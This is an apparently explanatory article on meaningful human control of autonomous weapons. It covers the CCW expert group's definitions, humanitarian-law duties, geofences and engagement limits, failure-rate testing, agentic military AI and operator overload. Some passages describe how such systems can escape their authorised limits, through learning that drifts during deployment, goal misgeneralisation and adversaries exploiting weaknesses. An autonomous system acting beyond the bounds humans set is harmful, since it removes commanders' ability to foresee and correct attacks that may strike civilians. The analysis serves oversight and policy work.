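# Governance and engineering approaches to meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

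## What is meaningful human control, and why is its meaning disputed?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough control over the use of force to direct it lawfully and answer for it. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners make this demand mostly about autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and apply force to targets without a human operator intervening. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. They now hold these discussions in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

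Most governments say that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what that requires. Part of the disagreement follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that finds and strikes its target without human intervention. Control over such a weapon cannot mean that a person picks each target as it appears, but it could mean several other things.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

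Weapons of this kind predate the debate. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points to Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980 and can search for, track and shoot at an incoming missile without operator input. Sari illustrates target selection with the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, meaning a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target. Harpy detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and attacks a match. People have already chosen the area and the category of target (enemy radars) when the weapon finds a particular radar.

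The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a similar definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and notes that, as a result, the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though the GGE has left mines to an existing CCW protocol. Software that only advises people is not an autonomous weapon. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot act on them.

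On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report by consensus. In paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon combined with technological components, all "operating together". The system must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC had urged states to keep the draft of this paragraph, calling it "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

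A weapon can still fit the description if people define a set of potential targets in advance, as long as they don't determine the specific target or specific group of targets themselves. According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting held hours before the adoption, the Chair's example of a specific group was a particular formation that the attacking personnel had identified. "Any tank in this valley" would presumably be a set of potential targets, since the machine identifies which objects belong to it.

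Some delegations also objected to the word "lethal", arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon itself, as the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will recorded in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The Chair's draft of December 2025, the GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), answered this objection by including systems in its description even when someone uses them only to damage objects or cause injury.

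Delegates reached consensus on the final wording without settling what it covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, examines two of its phrases, "operating together" and "capable of". Earlier drafts referred to functional integration, which covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without the data. The Chair told delegates that "operating together" conveys the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a possible target, another may confirm it and a launcher elsewhere may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. All the parts operate together, yet it may be impossible to list in advance which of them make up the weapon.

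Sari argues that "capable of", read literally, could also cover any sensor or analytical program that can contribute to finding a target, even one that is not itself a weapon. States might then have to put such equipment through the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons. Before the adoption, the Chair stated that the description depends on a system's capability, not its purpose or primary function. This suggests that a gun with an automatic mode counts even if its makers meant crews to fire it by hand, but it does not specify how much of the surrounding network is part of the "system". A commander who has to understand and limit a weapon needs to know which sensors and programs belong to it.

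The meanings of the verbs in the definition are also unsettled. Sari counts at least five senses of "identify" in the GGE's debates, from a sensor's bare detection of an object to a legal finding that the object is a lawful target. Britain told the group in 2018 that systems such as Phalanx detect targets but do not select them by their own reasoning, which would leave one of the most familiar examples outside the definition. Because paragraph 25 joins its verbs with "and", a weapon must be able to perform all three tasks to meet the definition. Critics of that choice saw a loophole in which, if "select" means final approval, a system falls outside the definition even when a person approves whatever the machine proposes and so has little control. Sari would read "select" broadly and ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they hand to the machine. That question seems more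 useful because its answer does not depend on the boundaries between the verbs.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. A human-in-the-loop weapon fires only after a person approves the engagement. A human-on-the-loop weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon attacks without anyone approving or supervising.

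The labels describe a person's position in the decision process, but not what that person knows or whether they could realistically refuse. Someone in the loop may have a screen and a button but no independent way to check what the screen shows. Jonathan Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists three ways in which the person in charge can lack awareness: they do not understand the system, they trust it too much, or they are missing the context in which it operates. Someone on the loop often lacks time. Elke Schwarz (2018), in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, observes that Phalanx and similar systems complete detection, evaluation and response within seconds, which makes it very hard for an operator to exercise control once the system is active. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons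 in use today, other than mines, have a supervisor who can intervene. The quality of supervision is therefore a much better indicator of control than the presence of a supervisor.

The label "out of the loop" can mislead in the other direction. A commander who confines an unsupervised weapon to a short flight over open sea, against one type of warship, may foresee its effects better than an analyst who approves machine proposals all day foresees theirs. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 incident near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. People chose the field, but the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that after a launch against a chosen area "we know everything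 will be dead" there. Both weapons fit the label, but whether either is under adequate control depends on facts it omits, such as who else could have entered the area while the weapon was searching.

### What the law already requires

Much of the common ground comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its obligations fall on people. The ICRC holds that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.

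The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and it also protects combatants who are wounded or surrendering. In one ICRC example, a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may instead strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a weapon is searching for an enemy radar on an empty hillside, and a column of refugees stops beside the radar. The radar is still a military objective, but striking it may now be unlawful, and a weapon that recognises only radars will still attack.

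Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If a commander has two suitable weapons and only one lets an operator call off a strike, the commander may have to use that one.

Hardly anyone in the debate rejects these rules, but lawyers disagree about when people must apply them to an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that users must assess every possible strike before activation, for the whole area and period in which the weapon will be active, and that only strict limits on targets and circumstances make such an assessment possible. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon will hit, so users cannot fully fulfil it at activation, when nobody knows who or what that will be. If so, some of the legal work remains after launch, and someone has to decide how people and machines should divide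 it.

### Where the phrase came from

The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British NGO that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons. The NGO shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a provision that requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.

Article 36, an NGO, had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its paper *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, made the ban part of a broader argument that international law should positively require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The paper was a response to British policy, since the UK government had promised always to keep weapons under human control. The NGO's director, Thomas Nash, called this an important commitment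 but wanted to know what it meant, as IBTimes UK reported in *Rage Against The Machines*. The word "meaningful" was meant to stop a government from keeping its promise through a formality. Article 36 wrote in a 2015 briefing that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* that people were dropping its ending, "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over attacks. Good design and a stop button might be enough to claim control over a weapon system, but control over an individual attack requires somebody to exercise judgement about that attack in its own circumstances.

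### Roff and Moyes's elements

In April 2016, Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to make the idea more specific in a briefing for CCW delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They begin with two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They develop four elements from these premises.

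- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon should behave as expected within known limits and degrade gracefully when it malfunctions. Operators should be able to find out what goals and constraints it is acting on.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the context of use. A very reliable weapon gives little control to a commander who is wrong about who is in the area.
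- **Timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention.** A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people answer for what they began or failed to stop, and the prospect of consequences shapes how they behave beforehand.

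In their intervention element, Roff and Moyes allow that "another system, process, or human" might intervene, so their framework does not guarantee that a person will be able to. They apply the framework's elements before, during and after an attack.

Kokhanovskyy's remark about Bakhmut expresses great confidence in the outcome, which bears on predictability. It does not establish other elements of meaningful human control, such as whether the operators knew who was in the field, whether they could have recalled the drones if a soldier had tried to surrender, and who would have been accountable for a mistake.

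The elements do not set a threshold. Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient" predictability, information and so on, and they accept that where to draw the line is a political choice. They are firmer that each attack needs its own human legal judgement and that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to. Yet they concede that nobody has defined an individual attack in practical terms, and that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. The ICRC uses a stricter definition, in which an attack occurs each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, and begins at activation. If a swarm hits twenty vehicles in an hour, a commander using a broad definition might judge the whole operation as one attack, but under the ICRC's definition the commander must be satisfied in advance about each of twenty attacks.

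### Why a vague phrase won support

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes explain that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and that the details were left open to encourage discussion and agreement. The phrase also let governments endorse human control without first deciding which weapons to ban or whether a new treaty was needed.

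Each side could read its own position into the term "meaningful human control". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so requiring such control would rule them out. The GGE Chair's later drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, which has left just as much room for interpretation. Shortly before the adoption of the September 2026 report, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law, and that it did not understand them to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

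Schwarz raises a more basic doubt, arguing that people who work with fast, opaque systems lose the capacity for moral judgement that control requires. Agreement on the phrase may conceal this loss even if it helps with legal accountability. If Schwarz is right, better wording cannot fix the concept. But this is largely an empirical claim about how people behave when they work with machines.

Attempts to define meaningful human control have taken three approaches. Engineers mostly ask whether the weapon itself is controllable, meaning that it stays within its limits, behaves predictably and stops on command. Socio-technical writers, who study machines together with the people and organisations around them, ask whether designers, commanders, operators and procedures together make the use of force respond to human reasons, and whether at least one of those people understands the system and their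 own responsibility for the outcome. Governance writers ask who can set rules for those people, demand an explanation from them and impose consequences if the explanation is inadequate.

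## What does control mean to an engineer?

In engineering, control means keeping a system's behaviour close to a goal while conditions around it change. Engineers usually do this with a feedback loop, such as the simple one in a home heating system. Someone sets a goal of 20 degrees, a sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares the measurement with the goal, and an actuator (here the boiler) adds heat if the room is too cold. The sensor then measures again, and the next cycle corrects any remaining error.

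An autonomous weapon has the same parts. According to a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, the weapon's control system is a specialised computer that takes in information from sensors, human operators and perhaps other autonomous systems, processes it and sends instructions to the weapon. The post grew out of a March 2018 roundtable in Melbourne and does not represent the ICRC's own position.

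Feedback corrects only the errors that a sensor measures. A guidance loop measures the gap between a munition's course and the object it is heading for, but not whether that object is the right target. It closes the gap just as well for a bus as for a missile launcher, and further feedback cannot undo the mistake after the strike. Much of the control that matters in a weapon therefore lies in the goal and limits people set beforehand.

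In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, the machine acts within them, and the person watches the results and changes the instructions if necessary. The person and the machine form a second, slower feedback loop, which works only if the person receives information, has enough time to act on it, and can send a command that the machine will obey. If a weapon finishes its attack before any report reaches the operator, the operator can correct only the next mission.

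*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command and control, uses Boutin and Woodcock's list of control characteristics, which fits this model closely. On their list, people should understand how the system works in its environment, monitor its reliability, and define and validate its objectives, targets and restrictions. The paper concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control of this kind.

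### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Engineers can build some of a commander's limits into the weapon. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS lists limits on target types, geographical scope, duration and the number of engagements, each of which reduces a different risk.

Restricting target types makes a weapon less likely to strike something whose status has changed. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The restriction still fails when an object looks the same but its surroundings have changed. If a crew abandons a tank and villagers start stripping it for scrap, the tank still matches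 the weapon's target profile, and the weapon may be unable to recognise the villagers.

Limits on area, often called geofences, keep a weapon out of places the commander has not assessed. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a geofence on VISTA, an experimental F-16 jet. In one test the pilot flew towards the boundary, and after about 100 seconds the software gradually took control. It returned control at about 150 seconds, once the pilot chose to fly away. The software also enforced a minimum altitude and a limit on the load that manoeuvres put on the aircraft.

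The tests are good evidence that software can hold a boundary even when a pilot pushes against it. A boundary also needs a margin, because in the tests the load computed by the software stayed within the limit while the load measured by onboard instruments went slightly over. A geofence likewise depends on the aircraft's estimate of its own position, which an enemy may be able to corrupt by jamming. It also restrains only the weapon, so civilians can still enter the area.

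A time limit reduces that last risk by restricting how much can change between the commander's assessment and the last possible strike. To set the limit, someone has to estimate how fast the area changes. An hour may be reasonable over open sea, while five minutes may be too long beside a market.

Capping the number of engagements limits the damage when a weapon repeats an error, as software is likely to do. A weapon that mistakes one tractor for a rocket launcher will probably make the same mistake with the next tractor of that model. A cap of two engagements prevents a third strike, but it does not make either of the first two more likely to be correct.

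### Stopping, watching and recording

A deactivation command lets a person end an attack that has started to go wrong. It needs a working communications link, which enemies try to jam, and enough time for the operator to act. If a weapon strikes three seconds after it detects a target and the operator needs ten seconds to understand the display, the command can prevent the second strike but not the first. Designers can add a mechanism that shuts the weapon down automatically after a set time or when it loses the link, though a weapon that destroys itself over a town may cause the harm the mechanism was supposed to prevent.

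The interface determines what the supervisor knows. A useful interface shows what the weapon has detected, how reliable that detection is, and how much of the permitted time and area remains. An interface can fail by leaving out the relevant fact or by showing a number that people misread. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes a misleading display more dangerous.

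Logs contribute to control only after an attack. They let investigators reconstruct what the weapon detected, what it did and who authorised it, so that engineers can correct the design and commanders can answer for the decision. The log may be lost if the weapon explodes before transmitting the data. Even a complete log may not explain an error. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that opaque models make failures hard to diagnose. For example, investigators might know that the software labelled a tractor as a launcher but not what in the image caused the error.

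Designers can also bar a weapon from changing its own mission parameters, so that software cannot extend the search area or add a target type. The December 2025 draft would stop a system from "significantly" modifying its parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 meeting, Türkiye understood the later version to allow autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised in advance.

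Even a strict standard of control can miss changes in how a weapon's software interprets its instructions. If the authorised parameter is "tanks" and the software continues to learn during deployment, the set of objects it classifies as tanks may grow while the parameter stays the same. To prevent this, engineers would have to freeze the recognition software as well as the written instruction, or retest the software after each change.

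### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to compare limiting where a weapon operates with improving how well it recognises targets. A weapon searches an area containing 4 military objects and 196 civilian ones. Its software flags 95% of military objects and 2% of civilian objects as military. The weapon examines each object once and attacks everything it flags.

Suppose a weapon correctly attacks 95% of military targets and mistakenly attacks 2% of civilian objects. In an area with 4 military targets and 196 civilian objects, it will on average attack 3.8 targets (4 × 0.95) and about 3.9 civilian objects (196 × 0.02). About half of its attacks hit civilian objects, even though both rates look good, because civilian objects far outnumber military targets.

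Now suppose the commander confines the weapon to a part of the area that contains the same 4 military objects but only 10 civilian ones. The software is the same, but the expected number of wrong engagements falls to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

| Illustrative case | Correct engagements expected | Wrong engagements expected | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 civilian objects, 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 3.8 | 3.9 | 51% |
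| Same area, detection raised to 100% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 49% |
| Same area, false alarms halved to 1% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 10 civilian objects, 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |

Perfect detection hardly helps in the crowded area. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate there from 2% to about 0.1% to match the narrower search. The commander gets the same benefit by choosing a different place to search.

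The calculation also shows how an interface can mislead. If the screen displays "95%" beside each flagged object, an operator might take this as the chance that the object is military. In the crowded area, that chance is about 49%. The 95% figure is the share of military objects that the software detects.

The example makes two assumptions that favor the commander. The first is that the smaller area still contains all four military objects. A real restriction will often exclude some, and if only two remained, the expected number of correct engagements would drop to 1.9. The second is that the commander's count of civilian objects is correct and stays correct. If 40 more civilian vehicles entered the area, the expected number of wrong engagements would rise from 0.2 to 1.

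Even when the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.2, the chance of at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if the errors are independent, compared with about 98% in the crowded area. Whether an 18% chance of striking a civilian object is acceptable is a legal and moral question.

This trade-off bears on the argument in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that it is paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict their capacity in order to meet a requirement for human control. The restrictions are a military disadvantage when they exclude real targets. But in the example, the commander who accepts a smaller search area also gains a military benefit, because the weapon is right 95% of the time instead of half the time.

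### What testing can and cannot show

The limits above depend on knowing how often the weapon makes mistakes. Suppose testers present a weapon with civilian objects in n trials and it makes no mistakes. Its true rate of mistakes, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

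Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, roughly what the crowded area in the example would need, testers must run about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 trials in total. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the target rate, has only about a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

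The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers photograph 30 trucks 100 times each, they have 3,000 images, but the software may get all the images of a given truck right or all of them wrong. In that extreme case the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The bound from testing also assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use. Suppose a weapon passes all 3,000 trials, but 5% of the civilian objects it meets in the field appear in conditions that the tests left out, such as snow, and it misidentifies 20% of those objects. Its overall false-alarm rate is then at least 1%, ten times the bound that the tests supported. Conditions also change during a war, as people repaint vehicles, bring in new ones and use old ones differently.

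An adversary weakens the inference further by looking for situations in which the weapon fails and creating more of them, for instance with decoys or by parking military vehicles among civilian ones. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 random trials may become common once an enemy knows how to cause it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* warns that small disturbances in the input of a modern machine-learning model can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that engineers usually have no formal theory that guarantees its behaviour. It recommends testing across a wide range of scenarios, including adversarial ones. Such tests can find weaknesses, but they do not produce a failure rate for the 3/n formula, because nobody knows how often the enemy will succeed.

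Colijn and Podar (2025) warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions. One risk they list is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, software might learn to recognise tanks by the mud around them. More tests on the same training ground would not reveal the problem, because the tanks there always have mud around them.

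### Testing systems that keep changing

Recent work on military AI has moved on to systems that are harder to test than a fixed image classifier. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current testing methods can justify in such systems. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions they depend on. They concluded that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and choose their own tools and sources, weaken all eight.

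One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. In an agent, each step's output becomes the next step's input, so a small early variation can change every later step. Two military staffs could give the same planning system identical information and receive different plans. Richard and colleagues add that correlated errors can make the uncertainty in test results look smaller than it is, which is another form of the problem with the 30 trucks.

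Another assumption is that test results remain valid until someone formally changes the system. But what an agent with memory has stored affects what it does next, so its behaviour can change and test results can go out of date without any update. The agent's inputs are also hard to fix in advance. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea chooses which platforms to consult based on the gaps it finds. If it consults different platforms in different tests, testers cannot easily tell whether a different result came from the test condition or the change of platforms.

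By the department's description, Agent Network presents options to people and so is not itself an autonomous weapon. But errors in such a system could still undermine control over one. The calculation above depends on the commander's belief that the area contains 10 civilian objects and not 196, and commanders may increasingly get such information from AI.

Richard and colleagues base their answer on the assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. For a weapon, the claim might be that false alarms stay below 1 in 1,000, the evidence might be 3,000 trials without a failure, and the argument would be the reasons to think the trials resemble the planned use. For AI agents, they consider the argument the weakest part. They propose narrower claims that cover a bounded mission and measured variation between runs, an expiry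 date for evidence, and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. Officials would then keep revisiting the decision to field a system as new evidence arrives.

Their findings are limited because they inferred most of the weaknesses from the properties of agents, without testing any systems. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may do better. Their analysis excludes classical machine learning, so it doesn't cover munitions with a fixed image classifier. The older statistical methods still work reasonably well for those munitions if the trials are representative.

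Procurement rules do not always directly require this kind of evidence. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the US Defense Department's core instructions on software acquisition and testing encourage continuous, automated tests, but are less specific about how to accept a system whose performance is statistical or how to evaluate it when conditions vary. Supplementary guidance from the department's AI office covers these points. A programme that followed only the core instructions could therefore run many tests without stating what failure rate it would accept, or in what conditions.

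### From values to requirements

Value sensitive design is a method for deliberately choosing the requirements that a weapon will later be tested against. Designers identify the people a technology will affect and the values at stake, study how those people understand and rank the values, and then translate the results into technical features. If accountability is one of the values, a designer might require a record of who authorised each mission. If timely intervention is another, the designer might build in a delay between identification and firing, so that identification does not automatically trigger firing.

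Verdiesen and Dignum applied this kind of deliberation to autonomous weapons with panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), the panels most consistently chose human oversight or control, predictability and accountability. These overlap heavily with the elements Roff and Moyes proposed in 2016, which suggests that people with different interests care about similar things. But agreeing on a list does not resolve conflicts between its items. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack may have to give up the time to intervene in order to survive.

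*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* tries to make such trade-offs explicit by scoring control. The score combines how well a state understands the weapon, how well it can predict the weapon, override it and audit its decisions, and how much time it has to intervene. The required score rises as the targets become more civilian, reaching 0.98 for wholly civilian ones such as hospitals. The paper's hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, below that threshold.

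The number is less objective than it looks. The paper acknowledges that the weight of 0.30 for override is a design choice, that it found no published study measuring how people weigh these dimensions against each other, and that its threshold has no legal standing. A weighted score also lets strength in one dimension offset weakness in another, so good records can partly make up for a poor ability to stop the weapon, even though records can't stop an attack already under way.

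Brazil proposed a different engineering tool to the GGE in a working paper that UNODA lists under 1 March 2024. The paper proposed an IEEE standard as a building block for confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust. Brazil submitted another paper on the subject in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. IEEE (2021), a professional association of engineers, published the standard as number 7007 in November 2021. The standard is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them precisely enough for a computer to process.

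*Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes an ontology in which one set of basic terms supports four vocabularies, covering norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. In the vocabulary on norms, an "agent" applies a "plan" made up of "actions", and the plan has to satisfy "norms". An industrial robot that halts when it detects movement nearby is an example, because a norm constrains its choice of plan. The vocabulary can describe whether an agent follows a norm, but Houghtaling and colleagues state that it does not define what is ethical in a given context.

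A shared vocabulary could help the GGE with disputes like the one over the word "identify". If diplomats had to choose a formal definition, they would at least discover that they disagreed. But the IEEE standard is not ready for this use. In *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025) recommend that ontological standards become the main source for debates on military AI, but they concede that the existing terms are generic and that the military domain needs its own. The concession carries some weight because Prestes chaired the working group behind the standard.

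Prestes and colleagues sketch a military vocabulary in which agents perform tasks and one or more agents are responsible for the outcome. They suggest that "agent" could be defined as in the IEEE standard, where a robot is a kind of agent. With that definition, the combined vocabulary would allow a robot to be responsible for the outcome unless someone adds a rule that only people can be responsible. The GGE's December 2025 draft rules this out by stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

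### Is autonomous control a form of human control?

The 2018 post on the ICRC's blog concludes from the engineering view that "autonomous control is human control", because people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. Even if the software learns, people specify how it learns. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision process that humans defined earlier, and the commander who activates it decides to rely on that process. Humans therefore still make the decision, but they make it before the attack rather than during it.

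On this account, meaningful human control means using whatever human or technical measures will make an operation follow the commander's intent and the law. That sometimes, but not always, requires a person in or on the loop. The post adds that some people want human involvement for other reasons, such as the dignity of the people the weapon may kill, and suggests treating this as a separate requirement.

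The argument is right that a weapon can be under human control without a live operator. The commander in the example exercised control before launch by confining the weapon to an area with 10 civilian objects. But writing a system's software does not necessarily give a programmer control over its effects. The programmer determines how a learning algorithm works but may not know what it will learn from a particular set of images.

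Commenters on the post made a similar objection. One could not see how programmers could still have control once a machine had learned something they had not anticipated. The reply was that developers must restrict what a weapon can learn and verify that any learned behaviour stays within acceptable limits. It left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. Another commenter pointed out that the weapon carries out human control only in a limited range of situations, and only if everything goes as planned.

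That second comment shows the main weakness of relying on a specification. Its writers can cover only the situations they think of, and others arise in war. They may have specified the tank's profile, the area and the time limit correctly without thinking of villagers dismantling an abandoned tank. They could add a rule about people near tanks, but the weapon would then need to recognise people reliably, and the rule would not cover other situations they hadn't foreseen.

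Defenders of the argument can answer that human operators also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and that the post allows autonomous weapons only where someone can show that they meet every constraint. This condition is demanding because, as the testing calculations show, test evidence covers only the conditions that testers sampled. Such evidence supports autonomous control best in simple, stable surroundings such as open sea, and worst in towns.

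Opaque software makes the problem harder. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares an opaque system that only informs a person with one that can also attack. If the first behaves unpredictably, the person who decides what to do next can still prevent harm, provided they notice the error in time. A weapon that engages targets autonomously removes that opportunity, and the result may be a mistaken attack that nobody could have foreseen.

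## Can a human operator really exercise control?

An operator with a veto can prevent a mistaken attack only if they notice the mistake in time and can act on it. Proposals to keep a person in or on the loop assume that the operator can do both.

### What an operator needs

An operator at an air-defence battery may see an object on screen that the software has labelled an incoming enemy missile. To check that label, the operator needs information from another source, such as someone on the radio who knows where friendly aircraft are flying.

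The operator also needs enough time to read the display, consult a second source, decide and send a command. And they need to understand when the software tends to go wrong. An operator who doesn't know that a descending jet can resemble a missile may have every relevant fact on the screen and still not see why those facts matter.

Authority is the right to stop an attack, or withhold approval, without asking anyone else. If only a superior can cancel an engagement and the radio is down, the operator cannot act on doubts about the attack. Freedom to refuse is harder to verify from a rulebook. The rules may permit refusal, but operators will learn to approve if their commander counts approved targets per shift, or blames those who hold fire wrongly but never those who follow the software.

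Having plenty of one of these rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, an hour of review helps an operator little if their only map is ten years old.

### An illustrative time budget

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check an alert properly, and so can check three a minute. If five alerts arrive every minute, the operator must either leave two unchecked each minute or shorten each check to 12 seconds. If the unchecked alerts queue, 20 are waiting after ten minutes, and clearing them would take almost seven minutes even if no more arrived.

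Suppose 10% of alerts are wrong, a full check catches 90% of the wrong ones, a 12-second check catches 60%, and operators never reject a correct alert.

| Illustrative case | Alerts per hour | Wrong alerts that lead to an attack | Correct alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a minute, full checks | 180 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 a minute, unchecked alerts go ahead | 300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 5 a minute, unchecked alerts lapse | 300 | 1.8 | 108 |
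| 5 a minute, 12-second checks | 300 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 a minute, two operators, full checks | 300 | 3 | 0 |

Alerts rise by two-thirds between the first two cases, but wrongful attacks rise almost eightfold, and all the additional wrongful attacks result from alerts that nobody checked.

The effect of overloading an operator therefore depends on the system's default. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless the operator intervenes, so an overloaded operator lets mistakes through. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval, so the military loses correct targets when the operator is overloaded. Losing 108 correct targets an hour would put heavy pressure on the operator to check faster.

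Even an operator who can keep up on average will fall behind at times, because alerts tend to come in bursts. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a check begins is ρs/(2(1 − ρ)), where s is the length of a check and ρ is the share of the operator's time that checks take. If each check takes 20 seconds, then at two alerts a minute ρ is two-thirds and the average wait is 20 seconds. At 2.7 alerts a minute, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is 90 seconds, although the operator can still keep up on average.

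### Experiments on automation bias

The example assumes that an operator who has time for a full check will do one. Automation bias makes that doubtful. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to AI advice in a military task. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

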